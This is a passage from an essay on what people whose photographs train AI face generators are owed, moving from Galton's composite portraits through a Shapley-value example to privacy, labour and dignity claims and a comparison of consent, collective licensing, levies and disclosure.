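The claim that an unrecognisable person has nothing to complain about is older than computers. In *Composite Portraits*, a paper of the late 1870s, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton described lining up photographs of several people by the eyes and exposing each briefly on the same plate. With eight portraits and a total exposure of 80 seconds, each portrait was exposed for ten seconds. The result, he wrote, "represents no man in particular", and individual peculiarities left little or no trace.

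Galton's first subjects were men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery. The director of prisons had supplied their photographs for research into criminal types. Galton thought the blended faces showed "the man who is liable to fall into crime".

A prisoner could reasonably have objected to Galton including him in a composite portrait, even if his mother couldn't recognise him in it, because Galton was using his face to support a claim about men who looked like him. Being unrecognisable protects a person from some harms, such as embarrassment in front of neighbours, but not from every objectionable use of their face.

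The anonymity of a composite face is less secure than it seems. Galton had an engraver copy a composite portrait of three men for printing. The engraver had never seen the original portraits, but his copy looked exactly like one of the three men.

### Any 100,000 out of a million

Suppose a developer trains a generator on photographs of a million people, one each, when any 100,000 of them would have produced equally good faces. No single photograph was necessary, since the developer could have lost up to 900,000 without making the faces worse. But the photographs were necessary as a group, because the developer could not have built the generator with fewer than 100,000.

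The people in the photographs need some ground for a claim beyond the fact that the developer needed enough of them. If they have one, it holds even if the developer could have done without any one of them. A farmer needs rain to grow apples but owes nobody for it. If he hires a thousand people to pick the apples when a hundred would have been enough, he still owes all thousand their wages, because they worked under an agreement.

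If they have one, each person's share needn't be zero. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint product, gives each contributor the average amount their arrival would add if everyone arrived in random order. Suppose the generator is worth $10 million and requires both the developer and at least 100,000 photographs. In about 90% of the possible orders, the developer arrives after 100,000 or more photographs and completes the generator. In the other 10%, a photograph completes it, and every photograph is equally likely to be that one.

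- developer: 0.9 × $10 million = $9 million
- each photograph: 0.1 × $10 million ÷ 1,000,000 = $1

If the generator had needed 500,000 photographs, each would have earned $5. A person's share gets smaller when there are many substitutes, but it doesn't disappear. In an open market, though, the price could fall close to zero, because some of the 900,000 people left over would accept less.

The same example weakens the developer's defence in another way. If the developer can do without 900,000 photographs, it can ask permission and leave out everyone who refuses. This works only if the people who agree are varied enough. If nearly all the women over sixty refused, the generator would draw women of that age badly.

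### Privacy, labour and dignity

Ordinary people have the strongest privacy claims. The retired teacher can object to a company copying her wedding picture, whatever the generator later produces. This gives her a reason to demand that the company tell her about the picture and leave it out, but not obviously to demand payment. Models and actors have a weaker privacy claim over pictures they made for strangers to see, though their private snapshots deserve the same protection as hers. Privacy law can still help them find out whether companies used their data. The British actors' union Equity, which supports Monroe, has announced plans for tens of thousands of actors to demand this information, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*.

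If what people are owed depends on their labour, actors have a strong claim. An actor who can cry on cue has spent years developing a skill that a video generator can learn from her scenes. A photographer's model also works, at holding a pose and an expression. It is harder to say that a teacher who only smiled at a camera worked for the developer.

Property rights are a less reliable basis for performers' claims, because somebody else usually owns the pictures. Under the 2026 film and television contract, a studio that sells outsiders a licence to train a commercial generator on its actors' performances must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any" (Association of Talent Agents, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*, 2026). The studio collects a fee, but the contract doesn't guarantee the actors any of it. Lawyers Weekly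 reports that Particle6 claims the "personality, and likeness" of Tilly Norwood as its intellectual property, though no court has tested the claim. It would be strange for a company to own the likeness of someone who doesn't exist while the people whose faces made it possible had no claim at all.

Dignity protects models, actors and ordinary people equally, because it doesn't depend on what their pictures are worth. It would give them a say over degrading uses, such as Galton's criminal type or a generator built to make pornography, and paying them wouldn't necessarily settle their objections. But dignity gives them little basis for objecting to an ordinary leaflet, because it is hard to see how a woman is degraded if her photograph slightly influenced how someone else's reading glasses look.

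### Who would pay, and who would be paid

The proposed remedies have very different results in the example of the million photographs. The cost of consent below is based on Sony AI's benchmark, which cost about $30 per usable picture.

| Remedy | Cost to the developer or advertiser | Who receives something |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | About $3 million for 100,000 photographs | The people who agree |
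| Collective licence | $1 million at $1 each, plus administration | Everyone the licensing body can find |
| Levy | Whatever rate a law or contract sets | Whoever the fund serves, probably performers |
| Disclosure | A line of text | Viewers, who get information but no money |

Asking each person for consent is the best way to respect their privacy and dignity, but it is much more practical for a collection of portraits than for pictures from the whole web.

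With a collective licence, one organisation negotiates for everybody and shares out the money, as music societies do for songwriters. Bargaining together would stop the developer from playing one person off against another, but only if nearly everyone joined. A union with 160,000 members, about the size of SAG-AFTRA, could withdraw all their photographs and still leave the developer with 840,000. Studios still need actors to make films, which may be why the union's film contract has stronger terms on casting than on training. A law could extend the licence to people who hadn't joined, with a right to opt out. To pay them, the organisation would still have to identify the person in each unnamed photograph, probably with face recognition, and many would receive only a dollar.

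A levy avoids that search because it charges for the use or sale of generated people and pays the money into a fund. The fee in the commercials contract works much like one. A levy suits the complaint about lost work, since the fund can support performers without anyone having to prove whose face influenced which picture. It does nothing for someone who wanted to be left out, because the developer can pay the levy and keep her photograph. The teacher would also receive nothing from a performers' fund. A levy on all generators could pay for something that benefits everyone, but customers such as the pharmacy would probably pay for it through higher prices.

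Disclosure is by far the cheapest remedy and the easiest to combine with the others. It could help human models indirectly if customers prefer advertisements with real people, but if customers don't care, the label does nothing for the people whose images were used to create the face.
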